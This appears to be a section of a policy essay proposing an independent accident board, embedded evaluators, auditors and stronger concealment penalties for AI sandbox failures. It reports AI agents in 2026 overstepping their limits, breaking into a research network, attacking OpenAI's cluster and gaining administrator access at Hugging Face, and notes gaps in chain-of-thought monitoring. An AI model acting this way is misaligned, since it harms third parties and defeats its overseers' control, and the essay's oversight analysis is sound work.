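In aviation, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates civil accidents without needing an invitation. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, and it can compel companies to hand over records. It publishes its findings and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical staff to help, but their lawyers and insurers cannot take part. Federal law also bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

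A similar board for AI could have investigated events from the spreadsheet task in May through the attack on OpenAI's cluster in July. It could also have traced the open connection at Irregular to all four developers. If it had power over suppliers, it could then have checked Irregular's repairs, which outsiders have little way to do now.

Building such a board would be difficult. Crash investigators can usually take the wreckage to a hangar, but much of the evidence in an AI incident is records that only the developer's systems can easily process. The board would need its own secure computing and staff who understand how developers train models. It would also be wise to have another company's model read the records, so that the analysis did not depend on a model related to the one under investigation. Cybersecurity filters initially interfered with Wijk and colleagues' analysis, so the board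 would need an advance agreement for unfiltered access.

A board could not fully investigate every sandbox failure, so it would also have to choose its cases. Scoring failures by how few protections remained, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, would help it focus on the most serious near misses. If it investigated only failures that caused deaths, it would have examined none of those in 2026, because nobody died.

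### Evaluators, auditors and prosecutors

Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators might notice warning signs before an attack. On 27 June, an evaluator could have asked why agents that were breaking into the research network should keep running. But the benefit depends on what evaluators may read, whether they can stop a run and whom they may tell. If a company can remove them, they face the pressure that METR described, but daily rather than for six days.

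Auditors work on a schedule and can examine the whole organisation, including whether warnings reach someone with the authority to act. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits in California, and Illinois has taken up the idea of an audit law in SB 315. An auditor could notice, without having to discover a zero-day, that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring did not cover its cybersecurity tests.

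The usual weakness of auditing is that auditors may go easy on the clients who pay them. The FRONTIER bill would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent of the industry. Audits can also miss what happens between visits. For example, OpenAI's agents went from first using the main message board to having administrator-level access at Hugging Face in about three and a half days.

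Government investigators can demand documents that companies would rather keep private. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the July attack, and the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate have begun their own inquiries. Even if the attack was not reportable, Bonta may be able to act under SB 53, which penalises large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks. Those frameworks must address models that get round oversight inside the company.

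These inquiries are mainly about whether somebody broke a law or misled the public. That is worth knowing, but it wouldn't explain why agents attacked Hugging Face or how to prevent the next attack. Their requests also need to be legally binding. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records "to little avail", Mission Local reports.

A company can abandon its commitments under the voluntary White House accord without breaking any law. Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide safety pact on 4 September, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such agreements can begin quickly and may help developers share warnings, but they are least effective when a company has something to hide.

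An accident board and embedded evaluators would work well together. Evaluators can notice trouble early, and a board with legal powers can take over when it becomes serious, without worrying whether the company will invite it back. Until then, auditors could check that evaluators have the access the company promised.

### Would more reporting lead to more silence?

Developers have reasonable concerns about disclosure. A detailed report could show attackers how to exploit a flaw before anyone has repaired it. It could also become evidence against the company that wrote it, and a developer that expects punishment may look less carefully for its own failures.

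The first concern is mostly about timing. A developer can tell the victim at once so that it can protect itself, tell the maker of the faulty software privately, and leave technical details out of the public account until a fix is available. OpenAI reported the flaws in its package service to JFrog this way. Regulators would need to store reports securely, since a list of unfixed weaknesses in AI laboratories would attract attackers.

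Liability is a harder problem. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state attorney general, who can sue developers. NASA, which collects pilots' reports of near misses, has no such power. New York's arrangement may be right for serious harm, but it could discourage developers from reporting a failure when they are unsure whether they have to.

Still, the events of 2026 don't suggest that leniency is enough to get developers to disclose sandbox failures. No law punished them for doing so, and some were open about theirs. But Google kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins until outsiders reported them, and OpenAI did the same with its agents' posts on the German wiki. A company can keep quiet because it fears damage to its reputation, even if it faces no fine.

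The existing fines are also small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, and New York will allow $3 million for repeat violations. Suppose disclosure costs a developer $10 million in staff time, lost customers and legal trouble. If it hides the incident and somebody finds out, it pays the same $10 million plus a $1 million fine. On money alone, hiding costs less on average unless the chance of discovery is above about 91% (10/11). A $10 million fine would lower that threshold to 50%.

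A higher chance of being caught has the same effect as a bigger fine, but SB 53 does little to raise that chance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

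Whistleblowers could help, and SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report serious dangers to the attorney general, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. Gluck notes that New York's law has no such protection. These channels are most useful when staff understand the importance of what they have seen, and staff at OpenAI did not always understand it in May and June.

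The fairest arrangement would punish concealment much more heavily than the failure itself. A developer that promptly reported a near miss could be exempt from fines for it, provided it had not been reckless and nobody had been seriously harmed. Victims would keep their right to compensation, since OpenAI's openness should not leave Hugging Face to cover its own losses. A developer that knowingly hid a failure would lose the exemption and face a penalty large enough to matter to a company of its size.
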